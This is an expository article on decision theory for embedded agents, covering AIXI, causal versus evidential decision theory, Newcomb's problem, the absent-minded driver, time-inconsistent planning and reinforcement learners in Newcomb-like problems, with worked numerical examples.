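# Decision theory for agents that are part of their environment and can modify themselves: one-step and sequential models

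## Agents inside the world they act on

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose among its options given its beliefs and values. The standard theory assumes that the agent is separate from the world it acts on, like a gambler betting on a race, and that its way of deciding never changes. Neither assumption holds for real agents. A program's actions may affect the computer it runs on, and other people or programs can read it, copy it and plan around it. Researchers in philosophy and artificial intelligence therefore model the agent as part of its environment, an *embedded agent*, and study when it would choose to change its own program, its goals or its rule for choosing.

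### The agent outside its world

In the standard model, which its critics call *dualistic*, the agent and the environment are separate and take turns. The agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back a *percept*, which is an observation, usually with a reward attached. The alternating string of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The environment is also a rule, which assigns probabilities to the next percept given a history and the latest action.

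To compare policies one needs a score. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. For a policy π in an environment ν, the *value function* after a history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. Reward does the work of utility here; other versions give each percept a utility and add the utilities up over a fixed lifetime. Since an agent rarely knows which environment it is in, belief enters as a list of candidate environments with a weight on each. After every percept, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the candidates that had made that percept likely and lowers the weight of the others.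 The agent then plans against the weighted average.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies this scheme with every environment that a computer program could generate as a candidate. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count for more. At each step AIXI discards the programs that would not have produced its percepts so far. It then searches the tree of possible futures, averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximizing over its own actions, and performs the first action of the best plan. No computer can carry out this calculation, but AIXI serves as an ideal because, under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment.

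*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent outside its environment to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He acts by pressing buttons and observes the game as pixels on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and may be unsure only about which game he is playing. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he never has to think about himself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI in the same terms. AIXI's actions adapt to what it observes, but nothing in the environment overwrites its policy.

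### The agent as part of its world

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her decisions are themselves facts about that world, and this changes her situation in several ways.

Others can predict an agent that is part of their world. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually models the environment as responding to the agent's actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points to environments that respond to the agent's policy, because markets, institutions or other agents form expectations about its behaviour and act on them. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant because they expect him to steal is responding to his policy, since the theft never takes place.

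The world may also contain copies of the agent. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whether a twin should treat the choice as settling one action or two seems to depend on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

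Emmy's environment can also damage her. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot would keep going back into those rooms because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so each time it plans to behave properly once inside. Emmy can also rewrite herself, because her program is made of the same material as everything else she can manipulate. She could improve herself this way, but she could also make a mistake that leaves her with different goals.

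Finally, Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can simulate any algorithm, and each small part of it changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton occupying a finite region. Its designer can enlarge it without limit, but the environment always has greater capacity than any agent inside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer could in principle enlarge the agent until its capacity exceeded the environment's.

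Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty, as AIXI illustrates. AIXI's candidate environments are all easier to compute than AIXI itself, so none of them contains AIXI. The usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate requires the true world to be among the candidates, so it does not apply in a world that contains AIXI.

An obvious fix is to include the agent in the model. Meulemans and colleagues do this with what they call a *universe*, a single probability distribution that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such a model has a drawback for decision-making, as an example from *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The environment holds one hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip, another holds it in place, and the agent gets a noisy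 reading each time. A model that predicts the readings under every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because longer runs of holds can keep producing new degrees of confidence about the bit. If the agent never holds more than twice between resets, a model of what the agent and environment will actually do together needs only finitely many states. This model is smaller because it leaves out what would happen if the agent acted differently, which the agent needs to know in order to choose.

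The same problem arises in calculating conditional probabilities. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action A. Then P(A) = 0, and the probability of any outcome B given A is P(B and A)/P(A) = 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent always keeps a little doubt about its own actions, this probability is defined but not necessarily sensible. The web version of Demski and Garrabrant's essay, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore associates going right with malfunctioning, expects bad consequences, and goes left whatever lies down the right-hand path.

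### Two ways to weigh a single choice

Philosophers had already been arguing about how an agent should evaluate an act that is also a fact about the world. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two main answers into a common form. The agent takes one action a, receives one percept e, and gets utility u(e). The environment also has a *hidden state* s, which the agent cannot see when it chooses. The hidden state may influence both the percept and the action itself, so the joint probability is

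P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

A dualistic model directly specifies the probability of each percept for each action. When the agent is part of its environment, that probability depends on which states the agent thinks are likely while it considers the action, and the two theories differ on which states those are.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats the action as evidence about the state. It picks the action with the highest value of

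Σₛ P(s | a) × Σₑ P(e | s, a) × u(e)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) imagines reaching in from outside and setting the action. Setting it that way reveals nothing about what came before, so the states keep their original probabilities:

Σₛ P(s) × Σₑ P(e | s, a) × u(e)

The formulas differ only in the weight on the state, which is P(s | a) in one and P(s) in the other. In both, the probabilities of outcomes can depend on the option under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes that dependence in CDT as "causal rather than merely evidential".

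Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates them. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes, and that before deliberating the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

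Under EDT, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. The probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. Under CDT, the probability of a full box is 0.5 whichever choice the agent makes, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Changing the 0.5 changes both figures by the same amount, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

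Little of this depends on a near-perfect predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is q, EDT prefers one box whenever q × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000,000, which means q above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the two prizes differ so much in size. Everitt and colleagues argue that situations with this structure are fairly common because such weak predictors are enough, and they give the example of employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy. Programs are even more exposed to such situations, because a predictor may be able to read their source code.

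The right answer is still disputed. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in the box or it is not, and taking the extra $1,000 cannot change that. One-boxers reply that people who reason this way reliably end up with less. Everitt and colleagues prefer whichever choice yields the most utility, which favours EDT in this problem but CDT in the *toxoplasmosis problem*. There, half the population carries a parasite that lowers utility by 10 units and makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten adds 1 unit. Carriers pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Under EDT, petting has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, because petting is evidence of infection, so an EDT agent abstains. Under CDT, the values are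 −4 and −5, so a CDT agent pets the kitten. This is the better choice, because abstaining does not remove the parasite.

The hidden state in these examples captures only a little of what it means for an agent to be part of the world. It lets a fact about the agent influence both the action and the outcome, but neither theory's model contains the agent's program, as Everitt and colleagues concede. When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent running the same source code, the two moves match by logical necessity, and the arrows in a causal graph don't represent that kind of connection.

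### Changing oneself, and choosing more than once

A *self-modification* is an action that changes how the agent will choose or evaluate later actions, and theorists model it in different ways. It can be an ordinary action, as in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), where every action may combine an act on the world with the name of the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always names its present policy never changes, and if there is only one policy to name, the model reduces to the standard one. Self-modification can also be a special kind of decision. Demski and Garrabrant treat the creation of a *successor*, the later or new agent that an earlier one leaves in charge, as a problem of delegation. The earlier agent has full control over the design, but the successor may be far more intelligent, so the earlier agent has to trust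 it without being able to work out everything it will do. The environment can also make the change. In Everitt and colleagues' sequential model, the environment contains the agent and may alter its algorithm, so the agent's later actions may differ from those it planned. This is the position of the irradiated robot, which never chose to change, and what matters is whether it could have foreseen the change.

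The models also differ in how many choices they evaluate. A *one-step model* evaluates a single choice. In a *sequential model*, the agent acts, receives a percept and chooses again. This difference is important for self-modification, because a new decision rule has an effect only if the agent later uses it to make a decision or if someone else in the world reacts to the rule itself. Likewise, an agent can abandon the plan that made its earlier action look good only if it has a later decision to make.

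"One-step" most often means the choice of a single act, as in Newcomb's problem above, but it can also mean the choice of an entire policy, made once, before any observation arrives. MIRI describes a card game in which the two lead to different choices. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it is the best single act, because p becomes 0 and she loses nothing, whereas hiding it leaves p at one half and costs her 25 cents. But a policy of showing low cards is worse than never showing the card. Bob would read a hidden card as a high one, so Alice would lose a dollar whenever she drew high, an average loss of 50 cents. Never showing the card costs 25 cents every time. Under *updateless decision theory*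 (UDT), Alice hides even the low card, because that is the response she would have chosen before she looked.

*One-step-ahead planning* is a method for sequential models. The agent cares about its whole long future, but at each point it chooses only its next action and treats its later actions as events to predict. Wyeth prefers this method for embedded agents because it does not assume that the agent will control everything it does later. A robot that plans this way can learn that its actions tend to go wrong in irradiated rooms, and stay out of them. The drawback is that the agent must rely on predictions of its own actions even where it could have made a plan and kept to it.

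## Choosing a whole plan at once or one action at a time

An agent that will act several times can choose its whole policy at the start, which turns the problem into a one-step choice among policies, or it can choose each action when the time comes. In ordinary problems both methods produce the same behaviour. They can produce different behaviour if the agent's values change, if it forgets, or if the environment responds to what the agent would do as well as to what it does.

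### Why the two methods usually agree

Suppose a prospector owns a mining claim. She can sell it at once for 5, or survey it first. The survey has a 0.4 chance of a good result and a 0.6 chance of a bad one, and afterwards she either drills or sells. After a good result, drilling is worth 12 on average and selling is worth 8. After a bad result, drilling is worth −4 on average and selling is worth 2.

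To treat this as a one-step problem, she lists every plan and works out its expected payoff before doing anything.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Sell at once | 5 |
| Survey, then drill whatever the result | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (−4) = 2.4 |
| Survey, then sell whatever the result | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 |
| Survey, then drill if good and sell if bad | 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 |
| Survey, then sell if good and drill if bad | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8 |

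*Backward induction* starts from the last choices instead. After a good result she would drill, because 12 is more than 8. After a bad one she would sell, because 2 is more than −4. Surveying is therefore worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6, which is more than the 5 she would get by selling at once. She arrives at the same plan as before.

In general, write V(h) for the value of a history h if the agent chooses as well as possible from there on. Then

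V(h) = the maximum, over actions a, of the expected value of r + γV(h′)

where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor and h′ is the history extended by the action and the percept that follows. This is Bellman's equation, and it saves an enormous amount of work. With two actions and two percepts at each of five steps, there are 341 histories at which the agent may have to act. A policy names an action for each of them, so there are 2^341 policies, but backward induction makes only 341 comparisons.

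The methods agree because a policy's expected payoff is a weighted sum over the situations it may lead to. The prospector can improve her choice after a bad survey without changing anything that happens after a good one, so making the best choice after each result gives the best plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states the general result that, for an agent with perfect memory, a plan is optimal at the start exactly when the agent never reaches a point where switching to a different plan would do better. An agent that later carries out the plan it earlier judged best is *dynamically consistent*.

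This result requires the agent to score outcomes the same way throughout and to change its beliefs only by applying Bayes' rule to new percepts. The agent must also remember everything it has observed and done, which game theorists call *perfect recall*. The environment must respond only to actions the agent actually takes.

### When values or beliefs shift

For example, a trading program might have a *sliding horizon*, meaning that each day it counts only that day's profit and the next day's. It owns a machine, which it can sell for 1 on day 1. If it keeps the machine, on day 2 it can either sell it for 2 or lease it out. The lease earns 3 on day 3 but leads to a repair bill of 5 on day 4.

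On day 1 the program assigns no value to the lease, because all the lease's effects come after day 2. Its best plan is to keep the machine and sell it the next day for 2. On day 2 the horizon has moved to day 3, so the program counts the income on day 3 but still not the bill on day 4. The lease is now worth 3 to it and the sale only 2. It therefore prefers the lease to its original plan, although it has learned nothing new about either deal.

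The outcome depends on the kind of agent. A *naive* agent follows whichever plan looks best at the moment and assumes it will keep to that plan. It keeps the machine, leases it out and ends up 2 down. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given those predictions. It foresees the lease, which has no value by its day-1 standards, and sells at once for 1. A *resolute* agent sells on day 2 because that was the plan, and gets 2. The economist Robert Strotz introduced the sophisticated approach in 1956. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, he treated the decision maker as a collection of separate selves, none of which controls the others. The economist Peter Hammond later developed the contrast with naive choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

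The argument for being resolute is that both selves do better. The resolute agent gets 2 by either day's standards. The sophisticated agent gets 1 by day-1 standards and 0 by day-2 standards, because its money came in before the day-2 horizon began. But being resolute is difficult on day 2, when the machine is still there, the lease is worth more by the agent's current standards, and the agent has already secured the benefits of having been trustworthy. A sophisticated agent avoids this difficulty if it can restrict its later options. On day 1 the trading program would pay up to 1 to remove the lease from those options, and it could do so by rewriting its own code.

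A constant discount factor or a horizon that ends on a fixed date would also remove the conflict. With a constant factor γ, a reward on day 3 counts for γ times as much as the same reward on day 2, whether the agent judges on day 1 or day 2. The passage of time alone therefore never reverses its ranking of two plans.

A change in beliefs can cause similar harm. Suppose the prospector becomes so hopeful after any survey that she drills even when the result is bad. By her original beliefs, surveying is then worth only 2.4, so she should sell the claim at once for 5. If she fails to predict her own optimism, she will survey, expecting 6.

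### When the agent forgets

An agent may also abandon a good plan because of what it will forget. Suppose it sees the result of a coin toss and can stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and must bet on it. Stopping pays 2 after heads and −6 after tails. A correct bet pays 3 and a wrong one −2. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails, and bet on tails, for an average of 2.5. But after seeing heads, the agent would rather go on and bet on heads for 3.

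That is a real option only if the agent can remember a change of plan without remembering the reason for it. If it can't, it will bet on tails and lose 2. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem with this structure and conclude that a complete model must specify such abilities. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they compare the agent to an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell it whether to fire.

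Their best-known example is the *absent-minded driver*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other, so his plan must give the same instruction for both.

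If he cannot randomize, his best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. But when he follows this plan and reaches a junction, he considers it equally likely to be either one. Exiting would then be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit, even though he always knew he would reach a junction and his preferences over the outcomes have not changed. However, if he is a driver who exits at junctions, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

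Randomizing helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). His expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he is at a junction and has been following this plan. Over many trips he would reach the first junction every time and the second on two thirds of trips, so three fifths of the junctions he meets are first ones. He therefore has credence 3/5 in being at the first exit. Keeping that credence, he considers a new probability p to use both here and at any later junction. If he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Together these give

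0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The planned value of 2/3 gives 1.6, but p = 1/3 gives the maximum, 1.8. He now wants to exit at each junction with twice the probability he had planned. If he did this at every junction, his average payoff per trip would be 1, the same as if he never exited.

This recalculation is naive because the credence of 3/5 comes from the old plan. A driver who changes his plan at this junction would presumably have changed it at the previous one too, and so would reach the second exit less often. If the credence is made to match the plan, the recalculation leaves the plan unchanged only when the driver continues with probability 4/9, which still yields only about 1.19 per trip.

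Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. They argue that at a junction the driver controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he would continue at the other junction with probability 2/3, as planned. He is then at the first junction with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4, so exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he is at the first junction, continuing gives him a one-third chance of home and a two-thirds chance of the motel, which is worth 2. If he is at the second, continuing takes him to the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

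Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach and proved that an optimal plan always passes the test, but they doubt that it is the only reasonable approach. The driver would face identical circumstances at the other exit, so they ask why he should assume that changing his mind at this one has no bearing on what he does there. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue similarly that the driver is the same person reasoning in the same way at both exits, so if he changed his choice at one he would probably change it at the other too. The disagreement resembles the one over the twin prisoner's dilemma. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* classes the driver's situation as a Newcomb-like problem, with the unusual feature that no one is predicting him and his two choices match only because of his poor memory.

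Milano and Perea let the driver's credence that he is at the first junction depend on p, the probability of driving on that he is considering, so that it equals 1/(1 + p). His expected payoff at a junction is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. They argue that if he held any other credences, a bookmaker could offer him one bet before the trip and another at every junction that he would accept and that together would be certain to lose him money. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The absent minded driver* accepts the formula for settling bets at each junction but not for choosing how to drive, because the formula counts a trip past both junctions twice, although that trip pays only once.

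| How the driver reasons at a junction | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the original plan, or changes only the present action | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Lets his credence vary with his choice | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Recalculates until plan and credence match | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Recalculates once, with credence 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The original plan is best if the aim is to do well over whole trips, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to it is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They and others still dispute whether the driver can justify it by reasoning at the junction alone. Aumann and colleagues' test does not fully justify it, because inferior plans can pass too. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice and has forgotten its first turn by the time it makes the second. Its payoff is 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 otherwise. If it expects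 to go left at one turn, left is also best at the other, so two lefts pass the test. And if the absent-minded driver cannot randomize, no plan passes, although continuing is still the best plan. Wei Dai asks why the driver does not just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. UDT recommends doing so here, without using any probability of being at the first exit.

Recomputing the plan can be difficult in larger problems. With perfect recall, backward induction breaks the problem into small pieces, but an agent that forgets cannot choose separately in situations it cannot tell apart. Its expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, like 4p − 3p² above, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a close equivalence between such decision problems and the general problem of maximizing polynomials. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall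 Games* (2023) finds strong obstacles even to approximating the best plan, so it looks for plans that are stable at each decision point. Defining stability for an absent-minded agent requires both a rule for its beliefs about where it is and a decision theory. The decision theory determines whether choosing an action at one point also fixes the choice at other points that look the same.

Piccione and Rubinstein also let the driver modify himself. At each junction, a program computes his probability of continuing. He can then type Y to carry out its output, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some fixed probability p*. Suppose the program's output is 2/3 and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier junction. By the calculation above, he would prefer any replacement with p* between 0 and 2/3, although one would expect him to keep a rational program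 whatever p* is. The only program he would never wish to replace continues with probability 4/9, and it earns him less than the program that outputs 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to construct another test that the 4/9 program fails, so its stability is weak evidence that it is rational.

### When the environment responds to the policy

In Alice's card game, described earlier, Bob responds to her whole policy, so a policy of showing low cards costs her money when she draws a high one. Backward induction misses this effect, even though Alice has a perfect memory and stable preferences, because it improves each choice separately while holding Bob's interpretation fixed. Choosing the whole policy at once accounts for it. This is why UDT 1.1 replaced UDT 1.0, which chose a response to each observation separately.

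Newcomb's problem has the same feature, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such *static* problems, in which the agent's situation, options and probabilities are all given in advance. Defenders argue that this isolates the principle at issue, since Newcomb's problem sets causal reasoning against evidential reasoning and leaves everything else out. They also think a theory of single decisions has to come first, because it is easier to ask what kind of process produces good decision makers once one can say what a good decision maker is. People could see that cats pursue goals, for example, long before anyone knew about evolution.

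Critics object that static problems hide how the agent got into the situation. In the *smoking lesion problem*, for example, which has the same structure as the toxoplasmosis problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* quotes an objection from Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*. If everyone in the problem follows EDT, they all choose whatever EDT recommends, so the lesion cannot make some of them more likely to smoke. Smoking would then not be evidence of having the lesion, and an EDT agent would lose its supposed reason not to smoke. The post proposes using EDT from outside, to judge people who may decide by some other method. This makes the problem consistent, but it no longer concerns what an EDT agent in that situation would learn about itself.

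A broader criticism is that static problems leave out how an agent learns to act. An agent with limited computing power may have all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, so it cannot expect to get any one decision right, but it can hope to improve over time. Static analysis can identify a stable way of behaving, but not whether a learner would reach it or cycle without settling. The critics concede that their own approach, which studies what an agent learns in the long run, reveals little about a decision the agent faces only once or a mistake it cannot survive.

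### What learners do in Newcomb-like problems

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that face these problems repeatedly. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car compare careful and aggressive driving by switching between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving comes out ahead. Once the car always drives carefully, other drivers find out and start cutting in. Journeys then take longer than expected from the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

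In their model, a *Newcomblike decision process*, rewards and later states can depend on the probabilities in the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. In Newcomb's problem, if the policy takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 or 5. The average reward is 10x for one-boxing and 10x + 5 for two-boxing, so under any given policy two-boxing gives 5 more. But the policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalizes this model to environments that contain a copy of the agent and can run it on invented histories, for example to see how it would act if all its past rewards had been zero.

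The learners, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates for that policy become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses is a best action for an agent following that policy. If another action were better, its estimate would eventually be higher and the learner would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that keeps trying both actions forever can settle only on two-boxing, which earns 5 a round instead of the 10 it could have earned. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because it stops collecting evidence that two-boxing pays more. Bellman's equation also fails here because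 the best policy uses an action that is not best for an agent following that policy.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death has already gone to the one where it expects to find the agent. The agent's reward is 10 if it escapes and 0 if it meets Death. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction of random trials, so it never chooses the two cities with equal probability and can never settle on a policy.

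A *softmax* learner chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and becomes less random as a "temperature" setting falls. In simulations of a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, softmax learners reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, provided the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Learning moves a softmax agent away from that policy whenever it gets close, and they proved that the agent's policy almost surely never converges. They suspect that learners also fail to converge in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a loss gives a reward of −10 and a win gives 1. In their simulations of this game, learners kept changing the move they chose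 most often, and ε-greedy learners did so at longer and longer intervals.

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Ratifiability, which philosophers developed for single decisions, correctly limits what learners can converge to. But it could not show that some learners never converge, because that depends on how they explore and update.

The Newcomb result also depends on what the predictor responds to and what the learner evaluates. If the predictor instead forecasts each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, an ordinary reinforcement-learning model can represent the problem. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing then has the higher average reward, and a learner that tries both actions will discover this. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone who knows a program's source code may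 be able to predict its probabilities but not its pseudo-random choices. They also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of actions. These learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box.

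## Causal and evidential decision theory over many steps

An agent with a model of its environment can plan instead of learning by trial and error, but it must then decide what to infer from its own actions about the parts of the environment it cannot see. EDT and CDT give different answers for a single choice. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to an agent that acts, observes and acts again, and found two natural ways to extend EDT but only one for CDT.

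### An agent unsure of its own actions

In their model, the hidden state s may influence every action and every percept. Each action and percept may in turn influence everything that comes after it. The agent's model of all this is a probability distribution over the state and the history. For two steps it is

P(s) × P(a₁ | s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁) × P(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

and each further step adds one factor for the action and one for the percept. A dualistic model has no factors for actions. Here they express the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, such as how likely it is to pet a kitten if it carries the parasite.

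The agent follows a deterministic policy, which it finds by maximizing value, so these beliefs don't determine what it does. Its model must still give every action a positive probability in every state, because otherwise conditioning on an action could again end in 0/0. Leike and Everitt give a second reason in the code they published with the paper. An agent that knew which action it would take could decide to take a different one, which is a contradiction. They suggest reading the probabilities as partial information about the agent, or as what other agents believe about it.

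The agent's model therefore doesn't match its behaviour. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the model assigns one-boxing a probability of one half, yet a causal agent always takes both boxes. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch. They assume the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent, so that any problems come from planning and not from a bad model.

The agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. It adds up the utilities of its percepts up to step m and ignores anything later. Because the end date is fixed, the agent avoids the reversals that a sliding horizon caused in the trading program. A policy is optimal and *time-consistent* if, after every history, the action it prescribes has the highest value, given that the agent will also follow the policy later. The agent can find such a policy by backward induction. The agent is sophisticated in the earlier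 sense because it considers only plans it would carry out.

### Three value functions

Write V(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h and following the policy π from then on. Write V(h) for the same value when a is the action that π names. All three theories use the recursion

V(h, a) = Σₑ (probability of e) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

where hae is the history extended by the action and the percept, and the value is 0 once the agent's lifetime is over. The theories differ only in the probability they give the next percept. *Action-evidential* theory conditions on the next action. *Policy-evidential* theory conditions on the next action and on the agent following π for the rest of its life. *Sequential causal* theory intervenes on the next action, written do(a), which means setting it from outside as in one-step CDT.

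| Theory | Probability of the next percept | Weight on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h, a) | P(s given h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a, and π followed later) | P(s given h, a, and π followed later) |
| Sequential causal | P(e given h, do(a)) | P(s given h) |

Everitt and colleagues sum up the two evidential versions as updating on "what I do next" and on "the kind of agent I am". A one-step problem has no later actions, so the two coincide. Meulemans and colleagues build on the action-evidential version, partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

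EDT splits because later actions can be evidence about earlier percepts. If infected agents tend to pet kittens, an agent's plan not to pet one tomorrow suggests that it is healthy, and its health affects what it will observe today. Under CDT, a later action cannot carry this kind of information. The factor P(a | s, …) is the only route by which an action bears on the state, and an intervention deletes it. Intervening on all the later actions deletes all their factors. The probabilities of the later percepts then add up to 1 and drop out, which leaves

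Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

This equals the probability after intervening on the next action alone. Because of this result (Proposition 7 in the paper), Everitt and colleagues define only one sequential causal theory.

Unlike the evidential agents' choices, the causal agent's choice can depend on whether the modeller describes the same uncertainty as a hidden state or as chance in how the environment responds. Suppose the modeller rewrites Newcomb's problem with a single hidden state, so that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, while two-boxing yields $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 otherwise. Every probability that the agent could check by observation stays the same, so both evidential agents choose as before. The causal agent now has no uncertainty about the state to hold fixed, so it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and takes one box.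 The modeller must therefore decide what belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues call finding a general principle for this an open question.

### A delayed payment

The claim that CDT has only one extension depends on the form of the recursion. All three agents treat *past* actions as evidence, because the history h includes them. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses its boxes at step 1 but receives the money at step 2, after a blank percept. By step 2 its choice is part of the history, so the causal recursion assigns probability 0.99 to a full box after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The one-step delay in payment therefore makes the causal agent one-box, although its choice still has no effect on what is in the box.

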